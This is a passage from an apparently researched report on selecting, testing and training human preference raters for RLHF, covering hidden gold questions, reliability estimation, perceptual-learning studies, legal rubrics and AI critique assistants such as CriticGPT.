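The choice of pairs matters even more. Take the rater from earlier sections who has a d′ of 0.3 and a push of 1 towards fluent answers. If the sound output is the more fluent one in all 20 pairs, this rater passes about 72% of the time. If it is more fluent in only half, the pass rate falls to about 1%. A test that pairs good answers with clumsy bad ones would therefore select people who like smooth prose. The test should instead include well-written outputs with subtle flaws, ideally of the kinds raters will meet in the job.

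Developers also test raters during the work itself by mixing hidden questions, which are pairs with known answers, into their normal queue. Raters can't tell which pairs are tests, so this catches people who passed the initial test but have since stopped paying attention. However, the pairs whose answers a developer knows for certain tend to be easy. Developers can make harder ones by planting a single error in a verified answer, though planted errors may not resemble the ones that models make on their own.

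Raters can also pass the work to a chatbot. Schwartz (2026), in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relays a report by the news site 404 Media that people who train OpenAI's models cheated by using AI. A qualification test can't show whether a rater will do this later, and hidden questions show it only when the chatbot gets them wrong. A rater whose chatbot answered every easy hidden question correctly would look excellent. Nakamura and colleagues tried to keep their crowd workers from using chatbots by disabling copy and paste and adding checks for bots.

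A developer can use test results to weight raters' judgements as well as to pass or fail raters. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) describes a method in which experts answer questions from their own field to which the answers are known, and those who do better get more weight when their judgements are combined. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) points out that any method that ignores performance assumes that differences between experts are random and don't persist. If that were true of raters, testing them would be pointless, because those who scored well would do no better than the others afterwards.

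### Matching raters to tasks and letting them decline

Developers can also draw on a varied workforce to match each task with someone from the relevant field. According to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), the people who do higher-paid AI training work include professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. Such matching worked well in Daniels-Koch and Freedman's simulations, where each judge's strengths were known perfectly. A label such as "psychology" or "programming" is only a rough guide to a real person's strengths, so it would be better to match people to tasks by their test results on each kind of flaw.

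No system for matching raters to tasks will be perfect, which is a good reason to let raters skip what they can't judge. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that Google had removed much of this freedom from contractors who rated its Gemini model for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. Android Authority recounts that the earlier instructions told them to skip a task if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. According to Kowatek's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, the new instructions told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. They could still skip a task if much of the information was missing or the content was harmful.

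Google responded that its raters do many kinds of tasks across its products. The new rule is defensible if the developer uses the notes. A rater with no medical training can judge whether an answer about drug doses follows the user's instructions and is easy to read, and the developer can then ignore that rater's view of the doses. If the dataset leaves out the notes, an untrained rater's guesses about doses will count as much as a pharmacist's judgement.

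Even random guesses make the labels less informative. If 70 raters judge a pair with 90% accuracy and 30 others who would have skipped it have to guess, the 100 labels together are only about as informative as 49 of the accurate ones, by the approximation in the last section. The developer would have done better to let the 30 skip. The loss is greater if they judge by fluency instead of guessing.

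The dispute with the contractors later widened to pay and job security, which GlobalLogic workers raised in a public letter in April 2025 (The Nation, 2025). That September, the Guardian published an investigation into the raters' working conditions. Soon afterwards, Slashdot's *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* relayed news of the job losses. Google told the Guardian that raters' feedback helps to measure how well its systems work but does "not directly impact our algorithms or models" (quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*). If so, an uninformed rating would not have entered a reward model directly, but it could still have affected Gemini if Google used such measurements to decide which version to release.

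Letting raters skip tasks works only if they recognize when they don't know enough to judge an answer. A rater who has learned a false rule about confidence intervals will see no reason to skip, and a rater paid only for completed tasks loses money by skipping. A developer could pay for honest skips and use hidden test questions to find raters who rarely skip but are often wrong.

### Five people who could spot AI-written text

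Sometimes the best predictor of skill is experience that isn't part of any credential. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) first asked five freelancers whether a person or GPT-4o had written each of 60 articles. Four of them, who rarely used language models or never used them for writing, did little better than chance. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds like the fifth freelancer's, and all four did well on the same articles.

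The five skilled freelancers, who had received no training or feedback, went on to judge 300 articles in total, half of them AI-written. Some of the AI-written articles came from newer models, and some had been paraphrased or rewritten to seem more human. The freelancers' majority vote was wrong about only one article.

Individually, they were less reliable than the vote. One of them wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round that used Claude. Another had been catching most of the AI articles, but caught only 16.7% of those from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none after the researchers had the model disguise its style. This person relied too much on signs of informality. The vote stayed accurate because the other four didn't make the same mistake, so its accuracy doesn't show that a single heavy user of ChatGPT can detect AI articles almost without error.

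The unskilled freelancers rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5 on average, not far below the skilled group's 4.4, so they would have had little reason to skip an article. Asking applicants how confident they felt would hardly have separated the two groups, but a question about how they used language models did, and the trial articles confirmed the difference.

Spotting AI-written text and spotting subtle flaws both depend on noticing details that other readers miss, and the skilled freelancers' main clues, overused words such as "crucial" and formulaic structures, can also weaken a piece of writing. But knowing who wrote a text doesn't establish how good it is. A medical answer containing the word "crucial" can be accurate, and a human author can be wrong. In a preference pair, both outputs usually come from a model, so recognising AI text doesn't help a rater choose between them. Russell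 and colleagues also picked articles that needed no specialised knowledge, so their results don't show whether any of the five freelancers could find an error in a proof. People like them would be worth testing as raters of style in creative writing, but their skill at recognising AI text is close to irrelevant for rating statistics.

### Estimating reliability from the labels alone

Known answers are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate each rater's reliability from the labels themselves. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. It treats the right answers and the raters' error rates as two unknowns, and uses each to improve the estimate of the other. For preference pairs, a simple version works like this:

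1. Take the majority's choice on each pair as the provisional right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy, a, as the share of pairs on which they chose the provisional answer.
3. Work out the answers again, this time giving each rater's vote a weight of log(a/(1 − a)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The full method tracks the probability of each answer and estimates a separate error rate for each kind of mistake. The raters' weights largely determine the result. A rater with an estimated accuracy of 90% gets a weight of about 2.2, one at 60% gets about 0.4, and one at 50% gets zero, so a single rater at 90% can outvote five at 60%. If most raters are better than chance and make their mistakes independently, the method is a good way to find careless workers and limit their influence.

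Recent methods for training language models, including REALM, RE-PO and RGPO, build similar ideas into training. RE-PO, for example, estimates how likely each label is to be correct from the current model's predictions and gives doubtful labels less weight. The method in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* also estimates reliability from the labels.

Agreement can be an excellent guide to expertise when the group's shared judgment is about right. Among the 12 golfers, those whose putts travelled closest to the group's average distance also tended to be the most accurate (the two rankings correlated at 0.89). Closeness to the average tracked accuracy better than the CWS index did. The novices who judged calculus scripts also agreed with each other, but much of what they agreed on was wrong.

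To see what happens when most raters share an error, suppose a statistician and four lay raters judge 100 pairs of answers about statistics. On 60 pairs the flaw is obvious and everyone chooses correctly. On the other 40, one answer contains the fluent misreading of a confidence interval, which the statistician always rejects and the lay raters always choose. The method compares everyone with the majority, which is right on 60 pairs and wrong on 40.

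| Rater | Real accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 100% | 60% |
| Each lay rater | 60% | 100% |

The estimates are backwards, so in step 3 the lay raters' votes get far more weight than the statistician's. The provisional answers therefore stay the same, and the method settles on them. The method also assumes that raters make mistakes independently, which makes this worse. Under that assumption, four people would be extremely unlikely to make the same mistake on the same 40 pairs, so one unreliable statistician is a much more probable explanation for the disagreement.

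Estimating reliability separately for each type of pair would do more harm here, even though people are better at some things than others. On the 40 confidence-interval pairs, the statistician never agrees with the majority, so the estimated accuracy is 0%. A rater below 50% gets a negative weight, so the method would count each of the statistician's correct choices as evidence for the wrong answer.

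A few known answers would remove the circularity. If the developer verified ten of the 40 pairs, the lay raters would get all ten wrong and the statistician would get them all right, and the method could start from those accuracies instead of from the majority vote. The developer has to choose the right ten, though. Ten pairs with obvious flaws would make all five raters look perfect. Choosing pairs on which language models or lay raters disagree would also miss the problem, because the lay raters agree with each other on all 40. The only visible sign of the problem is that one person keeps dissenting on the same kind of question. Asking that person to explain a few of those choices, and checking the explanation against a textbook, would take less time than collecting another thousand labels.

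## Training raters to tell good outputs from flawed ones

A developer who has found a few raters with good judgement may want them to teach the others. How long that takes depends on what the others need to learn. In one experiment, novices learned most of a notoriously difficult distinction from a page that took a minute to read. In other experiments, most novices still performed worse than the experts after hundreds of practice cases.

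### A one-page lesson on day-old chicks

Egg producers want to separate male chicks from females soon after hatching to avoid feeding birds that will never lay. The sexes differ in the "bead", a pinhead-sized bump inside the chick's vent. Professional sexers sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each bead for about half a second. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, tried to find out what the professionals were seeing. Biederman had studied a published figure of 18 beads, on and off, for almost twenty years without working out the difference.

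The two psychologists interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each picture. Once they knew where to look, they found that male beads are round and bulge outwards, while female beads are flat or pointed. They wrote a one-page guide that explained how to find the bead and what shape to look for, with two examples of each sex.

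Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of the task sorted the 18 pictures by sex. Half of them then read the guide, and everyone sorted the pictures again in a new order. Nobody received feedback. Five professionals also sorted the pictures.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Novices who read the guide | 60.5% | 84% |
| Novices who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professional sexers | 72% | – |

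The professionals scored far below their usual 98% partly because the pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. If each type had appeared as often as it does in commercial flocks, they would have scored about 84%. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect the rest of the shortfall came from using photographs. A sexer holding a live chick can squeeze an ambiguous bead and watch its shape change. In one photograph, a female's bead looked convex, and all five professionals called it a male. So the novices' 84% doesn't mean they could have done the professionals' job.

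The study also compared which of the 18 pictures each group found hard. The novices' accuracy across the pictures had a correlation of only 0.21 with the professionals' before the lesson and 0.82 after it. The increase suggests that the novices were now relying on the same feature as the professionals, which higher accuracy alone would not show. Before the lesson, they had mostly taken a large bead to mean a male. Size is a partly reliable cue, much like the length of an exam answer, and it misled them when a male's bead was small or a female's was large.

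The novices learned the professionals' mistakes along with their method. If a developer teaches every rater the same rule, they will all make the same errors in cases where the rule fails.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The novices who read the guide attended a different university from those who didn't, so the groups were not randomly assigned. This is unlikely to explain a gain of more than 20 points in a minute, though. More importantly, the researchers worked out the rule from the same 18 pictures they used in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the novices would have sorted new chicks.

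Professionals had learned much more slowly. On average, they estimated that they took 2.4 months to reach 95% accuracy and more than three years to reach their peak. They spent much of the later period learning very rare types. They practised on live birds while experts checked their work, and none remembered seeing a simple diagram. They also had a strong incentive to improve. One hatchery paid one cent for each correct bird and deducted 35 cents for each mistake, so anyone less than about 97% accurate would have lost money. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types would have saved them years.

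### Practising with feedback

Writing a one-page guide requires first working out what the experts are looking at. The alternative is to show learners many examples and tell them the right answers, in which case it matters which distinction they practise making.

Tanaka, Curran and Sheinberg (2005), in *The Training and Transfer of Real-World Perceptual Expertise*, trained 21 students on ten species of owl and ten species of wading bird over a week. Each student learned to name the species in one family but only to label birds in the other as "owl" or "wading bird". They saw both families equally often. Before and after training, they saw pairs of pictures, each for 0.15 seconds, and judged whether the birds belonged to the same species. For pictures used in training, sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.87 to 4.13 in the family whose species they had learned, but only from 1.66 to 2.21 in the other.

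Much of that advantage was specific to the practice pictures. The table compares how students with each kind of training did on pictures they had never seen.

| New pictures | d′ after learning species | d′ after learning only the family |
|---|---|---|
| Wading birds, familiar species | 2.37 | 1.85 |
| Owls, familiar species | 2.81 | 1.85 |
| Wading birds, new species | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Owls, new species | 1.90 | 1.67 |

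The advantage extended to new pictures of familiar species and to new species of wading bird. For new species of owl, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

A rater who only picks the better of two outputs can see thousands of them without having to distinguish a false claim from an unsupported one, and so may resemble a student who calls every bird an owl. Asking raters to name the flaw during training would require that finer distinction, although Tanaka and colleagues' experiment involved only birds, not model outputs.

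Experiments with medical images come closer to rating, because learners have to find defects. In three of them, people with no medical training practised with immediate feedback and then judged images they hadn't seen. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues taught students to spot broken hips on X-rays (*Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, 2017). Sha, Toh and colleagues taught people to spot lung tumours on chest X-rays (*Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs*, 2020). Marris, Perfors and colleagues had people grade liver fat from 1 to 7 on ultrasound images (*Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, 2023).

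| Task | Practice | Before | After, on new images | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip fractures | 1,280 views over two days | 56% correct | About 90% correct | About 94% correct |
| Lung tumours | 720 pairs over four days | d′ about 0 | d′ about 0.8 | Not tested |
| Liver fat | 400 images, about an hour in total | Off by about 1.9 grades | Off by about 1.2 grades | Off by about 0.75 grades |

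The "before" figure for hip fractures comes from similar students in two shorter versions of the experiment.

Learning transferred to new images in all three studies, but participants still struggled with the hardest cases. After four days of practice, Sha and colleagues' participants reported a tumour in 66% of the images with the most obvious tumours. They reported one in 41% of the images with the subtlest tumours and in 41% of healthy images, so they still couldn't tell those two groups apart.

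Accuracy on practice cases can also be misleading. Sha and colleagues removed the tumours from some images and found that participants could still classify the images they had practised on, but not new ones. The participants had apparently memorised irrelevant details, such as an unusually dark rib cage. A rater might also remember that an answer about diets was wrong without learning why.

People also differed greatly in how much they learned. Chen and colleagues estimated that the five best novices on the hip task would have matched qualified radiologists after about 1,100 images, or 52 minutes of practice. The average novice had not reached even a junior radiologist's level after 1,280 images. To keep luck from inflating the top five's scores, the researchers selected them on one half of the test and scored them on the other. A developer could train a large group of raters briefly and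 keep the people who learn fastest.

### When pointing out the feature helps

Marris and colleagues tested two ways to improve on plain practice. They asked radiologists to name the features they used to judge liver fat, then gave some learners feedback with arrows, circles and short descriptions of those features. Other learners studied one feature at a time. In an experiment with 200 people, neither method helped, alone or combined.

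Chick sexing depends mostly on one contrast that is either present or absent, in a place a beginner can learn to find. The liver features vary by degree, and their meaning can change from image to image. Further questioning showed that the radiologists were reasoning from how ultrasound works. For example, if they noticed that the machine's signal had been set too high, they might interpret the brightness of the tissue differently. Such an image would mislead a beginner who had learned only that bright tissue means fat.

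This suggests that some flaws in text are easier to teach by rule than others. "Check whether the 95% describes the method or this one interval" gives a rater a definite place to look and two possible answers, while "Check whether the argument is convincing" gives neither. Research on AI-generated faces has also had mixed results. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) describes one earlier study in which repeated feedback improved people's accuracy and another in which telling them about visible artifacts made almost no difference.

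The choice of practice cases matters too. Students who practised only on difficult X-rays did worse on the final test than those who practised on a random selection, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to learn faster. Students who saw 320 images twice did as well as those who saw 640 once. Someone developing a training course would therefore need fewer verified examples, but should include some easy ones.

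Practising on pairs gave mixed results. Sha and colleagues' participants compared a healthy image with an abnormal one and then improved at judging single images. In Marris and colleagues' experiment, people who practised by comparing livers improved about half as much as those who practised grading them one by one. But the final test asked for single grades, which gave those who had practised grading an advantage. Raters compare outputs in their work, so practising on pairs should suit them better than it suited the people learning to grade livers.

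### Learning to recognise model text

The closest test on text written by a language model is Milička and colleagues' experiment, in which Czech readers compared 100-word passages by people and by GPT-4o. Readers who were told the right answer after each pair, without an explanation or a list of clues, were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who received no feedback.

The 65.1% is an average over the whole session, including the early pairs, before the readers had learned much. In the study's statistical model, the estimated odds of a correct answer in the feedback group more than doubled from the first pair to the last. If raters of answer quality improved from 55% to 65% accuracy, a developer would need only about a ninth as many labels to detect a preference, provided the remaining errors were random.

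Feedback weakened the readers' false belief that the easier passage was the human one, but didn't remove it. Their odds of being right were still 3.4 times higher on pairs where the easier passage really was the human one, compared with nearly eight times for readers without feedback. The experiment ended after one session and used only GPT-4o, so it doesn't show how long the improvement would last or whether it would carry over to another model.

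Milička and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief instruction on text from older GPT models. Only instruction that included examples produced a statistically significant improvement. Written advice about which cues to trust may not be enough if readers have never seen those cues in real text.

Participants who said they used AI often were no better at this task than those who rarely did, with or without feedback. This appears to conflict with Russell and colleagues' study, in which five freelancers who used language models heavily for writing and editing could recognise AI-written articles without any training.

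How people use the models may explain the difference. Someone can use a chatbot every day to fix code or look up facts without paying attention to its prose. Russell and colleagues' unskilled freelancers included people who used language models only for tasks other than writing. But a person who edits AI drafts for a living knows where each draft came from and has to find what is wrong with it, which resembles practice with labelled examples. The students likewise did better on birds whose species they had learned than on birds they had merely seen.

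This explanation hasn't been tested, and the studies differed in other ways. There were only five freelancers, and they read whole English articles, which contain many more clues than 100 words of Czech. The Czech result is also imprecise. Within its margin of error, daily users' odds of being right could be more than twice those of people who never use AI.

### A training design for raters

These experiments suggest a way to train raters. A specialist would start with an answer they had verified and write a second version containing one flaw. In the confidence interval example, the versions could differ only in the sentence explaining what the 95% refers to. Because nothing else differs, a rater can't succeed by choosing the longer or neater answer, and the important difference is easier to find.

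Each practice trial could then go as follows:

1. The rater chooses the better answer or says that neither has a flaw.
2. The rater marks the sentence that decided the choice and names the type of flaw.
3. The program immediately gives the correct answer, highlights the sentence and states the check that would have exposed the flaw.
4. The next pair contains a different type of flaw, and the first type returns a few pairs later.

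Naming the flaw makes raters practise the finer distinction, and marking the sentence that contains it shows whether they chose correctly for the right reason. *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (DiGirolamo, DiDominica and colleagues, 2023) reports success with a similar method. Twenty novices learned to recognise normal skin tissue and four kinds of damage, with feedback that highlighted the damaged area. The program mixed the categories and stopped showing one only after a learner had identified it correctly and quickly three times in a row. After training, the novices could tell normal from abnormal tissue better than chance when they saw an image for half a second.

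Mixing the types also stops raters from knowing in advance what to look for. If they judged 50 confidence interval pairs in a row, they would learn to go straight to the 95%, but in real work nobody would tell them the problem was there.

Pairs that are identical except for the flaw are a good way to introduce it, but they don't prepare raters for the conditions that usually mislead them. Later pairs should therefore vary in style, with the flawed answer longer or more polished in about half of them. The course also needs pairs in which both answers are sound and, because of the hip X-ray result, easy pairs.

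Raters need to see sound answers as well as flawed ones, because training can make people more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) notes that earlier training helped people to catch fake images but not to recognise real ones. In its own experiment, an expert spent 30 minutes showing US government analysts patterns in 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and the analysts became better at distinguishing them.

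Advice can mainly increase suspicion, as Russell and colleagues showed, though their learner was a language model. They compiled the freelancers' clues into a guidebook and gave it to GPT-4o. When the model reasoned step by step, the guidebook raised the share of AI-written articles it caught from 42% to 78%, but also raised its false alarms on human articles from 2% to about 11%. Its d′ rose only from about 1.9 to 2.0, so it became barely better at telling the two apart.

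The guidebook would still be worth trying with people, because the freelancers noticed different things. One noticed that the models kept reusing certain names. About two-thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude contained an Emily or a Sarah. Another freelancer judged whether quotations sounded natural. A course could teach every rater the clues that each expert found separately.

Finally, the developer needs to test raters before and after the course on new pairs, including outputs from a model that the course didn't use. For comparison, some randomly chosen raters should practise without feedback. To have a 90% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 55% to 65%, the developer would need about 500 judgements before training and another 500 after it. Fifty raters could supply these by judging ten pairs in each test.

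### What researchers have tested on preference raters

None of the experiments described so far trained people to choose the better of two chatbot answers. The closest test of training for preference raters is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). Participants watched simple animations of two routes taken by a vehicle on a grid and said which they preferred. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

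A rater can compare such routes in at least two sensible ways: by adding up the points earned so far, or by judging how far the moves fell short of the best possible ones. A vehicle that collects a coin while driving away from its destination does well by the first rule and badly by the second. The researchers taught each rule to one group, using a worked example and practice with feedback, and taught a third group neither. Each group had ten people, and each person labelled 50 pairs.

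Both kinds of training brought labels significantly closer to the rule each group had learned, but this didn't always produce a better reward model. Reward functions learned from the labels of the group taught to compare moves with the best possible ones led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from the untrained group's labels. The labels of the group taught to add up points gave comparatively poor results.

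The training also transferred only partly. When people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged routes in a different-looking space game, only the training in adding up points still changed their choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people were tired from learning the harder rule and then a new game.

The experiment shows that a developer can train preference raters to apply a standard. It doesn't show that training helps them notice flaws, because participants already knew how many points everything was worth. The table compares the evidence for each part of the proposed design.

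| Part of the design | Evidence from other tasks | Tested on preference raters in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | Learners improved on medical images and on human-or-AI text | Only as part of the training on routes |
| Naming the feature to check | Large gain for chicks, none for livers | Only as a rule for comparing routes |
| Pairs that differ in one flaw | No direct test, though pairs of different X-rays worked | No |
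| Mixed types of flaw | Worked for skin tissue, without a comparison with unmixed practice | No |
| Tests on an unseen model | Skilled freelancers took such tests without training | No |

A developer who adopted the whole design would therefore be running an experiment, and should measure the reward model as well as the raters.

### What training cannot fix

Feedback is useful only if the answer key is right. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives the lack of ground-truth labels as one reason preference data are hard to check. Developers can avoid part of this problem by planting flaws in verified answers, but someone still has to verify those answers. If a developer had relied on the psychology researchers who misread confidence intervals, the training would have taught raters the same mistake and made them more confident in it. For open research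 questions, there may be no one who can write the answer key.

Practice also can't replace missing knowledge when a flaw, such as a wrong date, leaves no visible clue. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) found that people showed only limited improvement at telling AI portraits from photographs over repeated sessions, perhaps because the pictures gave most viewers almost no usable clues.

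Partial knowledge can cause new mistakes. A rater who has learned that the 95% must describe the method will correctly reject the fluent answer about the diet study, but may also reject a correct answer about a Bayesian credible interval, for which the direct probability reading is right. The sexers who called a female chick male because its bead looked round made the same kind of mistake. Adding credible intervals to the course would fix that case, but a statistician would already know the difference.

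When quality is partly a matter of taste, a training course can make raters agree by teaching them its author's preferences. For example, if the psychiatrist who wanted explicit AI reminders in mental health responses had written the answer key, raters would have learned to penalise responses without them. The labels would then contain less information about what the raters themselves thought, and nobody could detect this from the labels alone.

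Whether that is acceptable depends on why the developer wants the ratings. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, raters who provide evidence about some matter, and raters who have the authority to decide it. Teaching a house style makes sense for the first role. For the second, training helps if it makes raters more accurate. But if a developer wants users to decide what counts as a good joke or a comforting reply, teaching them the right answer replaces their judgement with the developer's. In its early RLHF work, Anthropic mostly let its crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves.

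Training in a particular model's habits will also go out of date. One freelancer in Russell and colleagues' study relied heavily on words that ChatGPT overuses and did worse on articles by Claude, which overuses different ones. Lessons about the subject should last longer. To check whether the raters' skills still work, the developer would have to test them on each new model's outputs, which means paying a specialist to verify another set of answers.

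## Rubrics and AI help in place of expertise

A developer might change the task so that raters need less skill, instead of training them. Experts could write criteria for other people to apply, or an AI could point out possible flaws or judge the outputs itself. All of these can help, but only if someone in the process can see the flaws.

### Rubrics and preferences on legal work

A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, that a rater checks an output against. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with pairwise preferences on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a summary judgment brief. Legal experts had written a rubric for each task. Fifty-one practising lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, each used the rubric on some tasks and chose between two outputs on others.

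Legal work of this kind has no answer key, so the researchers deliberately created differences in quality. They had Claude Opus 4.6 do each task at three levels by telling it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and the handling of ambiguity. They then measured how well each method recovered the intended order of quality.

| Measure | Rubric scores | Pairwise preferences |
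|---|---|---|
| Individual comparisons that matched the built-in order | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Average rank correlation with that order, after pooling | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per judgement | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Pooling explains how 66.9% accuracy could lead to a correlation of 0.908. The dataset has about 17 preferences for each pair of levels on each task. If 17 lawyers judge independently and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Individual lawyers' choices were noisy, matching the majority of the others who compared the same two levels on the same task only 66.2% of the time. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the outputs, so this figure measures agreement about the levels, not about particular texts.

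The rubrics recovered the order poorly because most of their criteria did not separate the levels. When Yang and colleagues used each criterion to compare outputs of different quality, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The lawyers may still have applied the rubrics correctly. An excellent memo and an intermediate one that both contain every point the rubric asks for should score the same on those points, even if one analyses them in more depth. Different rubrics might have separated the levels better.

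### How much of the preference went with length

The higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. Someone who always picked the longer output would therefore have matched the built-in order far more often than the lawyers did. To test how much length had affected the lawyers, the researchers kept the excellent output in each pair and regenerated the weaker one to be longer. Twelve of the lawyers judged 300 of these altered pairs and chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs.

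If being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, length accounts for half of the fall, or 13.3 percentage points. That is about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, which leaves 7.0 points. The estimate is imprecise, and the remaining share of the advantage could be anywhere from 6% to 57%. Length can also be a legitimate cue, since a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and the regenerated outputs may have improved in other ways. But the better result from preferences is only weak evidence that the lawyers were responding to depth or precision. Yang and colleagues suggest that favouring longer outputs may also partly explain why choosing was so much faster than scoring.

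### What a rubric can carry

A rubric can let other people make the same distinctions as an expert when the expert can say in advance what to look for and the others can recognise it. The one-page guide to sexing chicks was in effect a rubric with one criterion, and so is the rule about what the 95% describes.

A criterion that leaves the rater to find the flaw is much less useful to a non-expert. For example, some criteria in the legal rubrics deduct points for invented material, but a rater would need legal knowledge or a database to tell an invented case from a real one. A rubric also doesn't help with flaws its author didn't anticipate.

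Yang and colleagues suggest that rubrics leave out tacit knowledge, because experienced lawyers recognise persuasive force and strategic judgement without being able to list their components. Their results don't give this idea much support. The advantage of pairwise choice, measured on individual comparisons, was smallest among the most senior lawyers, who should have had the most tacit knowledge to express. The advantage may instead arise because people find it easier to compare two things than to score one.

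The experiment can't show whether a rubric makes up for a lack of expertise, because lawyers did the scoring. A direct test would have lawyers and lay raters apply the same rubric to the same outputs, then compare their scores on each criterion. The two groups' scores would probably differ little on "states the filing deadline" and a lot on "identifies the strongest counterargument". Rubrics also record which criteria determined a score, an advantage the comparison didn't measure. This lets a developer find a bad criterion and rewrite it, whereas a preference label doesn't include the reason for the choice.

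### AI critics for code

An AI critique is more flexible than a rubric because it can identify flaws that nobody listed in advance. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an early OpenAI critique model based on GPT-4 and trained to find problems in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a reviewer should find.

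CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors from the same pool, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes per example. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they sometimes didn't know the software library involved. CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems more often than people did. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT did alone.

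The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much the critiques improved reviewers' judgement, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and the reviewers had already read the critiques.

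McAleese and colleagues did not train a model on the improved labels. They warn that critic models could introduce "new consistent biases" that make RLHF worse. If every rater reads critiques from the same model, they can all pick up its mistakes.

### Showing the evidence or showing the verdict

Later work suggests that people benefit more from the evidence an AI finds than from its conclusions. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online workers check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker was right about 87.7% of them, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. The researchers measured the AI's confidence by how consistent its verdicts were when it judged the same sentence many times. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, a majority vote of workers was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the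 AI. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then showed different parts of the AI's work to different groups. On the low-confidence sentences, unassisted workers were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw only search results and quoted evidence were right 73.3% of the time. The evidence helped when the AI's verdict was correct and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Workers who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right up to 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. This over-reliance cancelled out the benefit, even though the interface warned that the AI could be mistaken.

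As the workers gained practice, help became less useful. In a later round, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen to 82.7%, and showing evidence no longer improved results on the hard sentences. Showing the AI's full analysis with its verdict and confidence made the workers less accurate than they were with no help. An assistant that does well in tests with beginners could therefore harm the judgement of skilled raters.

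Sending only low-confidence cases to people works only if the AI is unsure when it is wrong. An AI that had learned a common misreading of confidence intervals might repeat it with high confidence, so no statistician would see those answers. The developer would need to send people some high-confidence cases too.

People differ in how readily they accept an AI's suggestions or earlier marks. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), people revising existing error marks on translations removed most of the false marks that researchers had planted, but a minority often accepted them. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people who viewed AI less favourably were more accurate at correcting its labels on emissions tables, because they let fewer mistakes pass. When rejecting a label took more effort because people had to supply the right one, they let more of the AI's errors through. However, they also changed fewer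 correct labels, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher than when no correction was required (68% against 66%).

### Experts who checked an AI's assessments

Subject knowledge might protect people from relying too much on AI. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) tested this with 12 people who had degrees and teaching experience. The participants scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, then saw an AI's scores and reasons. They rated their agreement with each AI score from 1 to 5 and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with ones at least two points away, and 26 of these planted errors were suitable for analysis.

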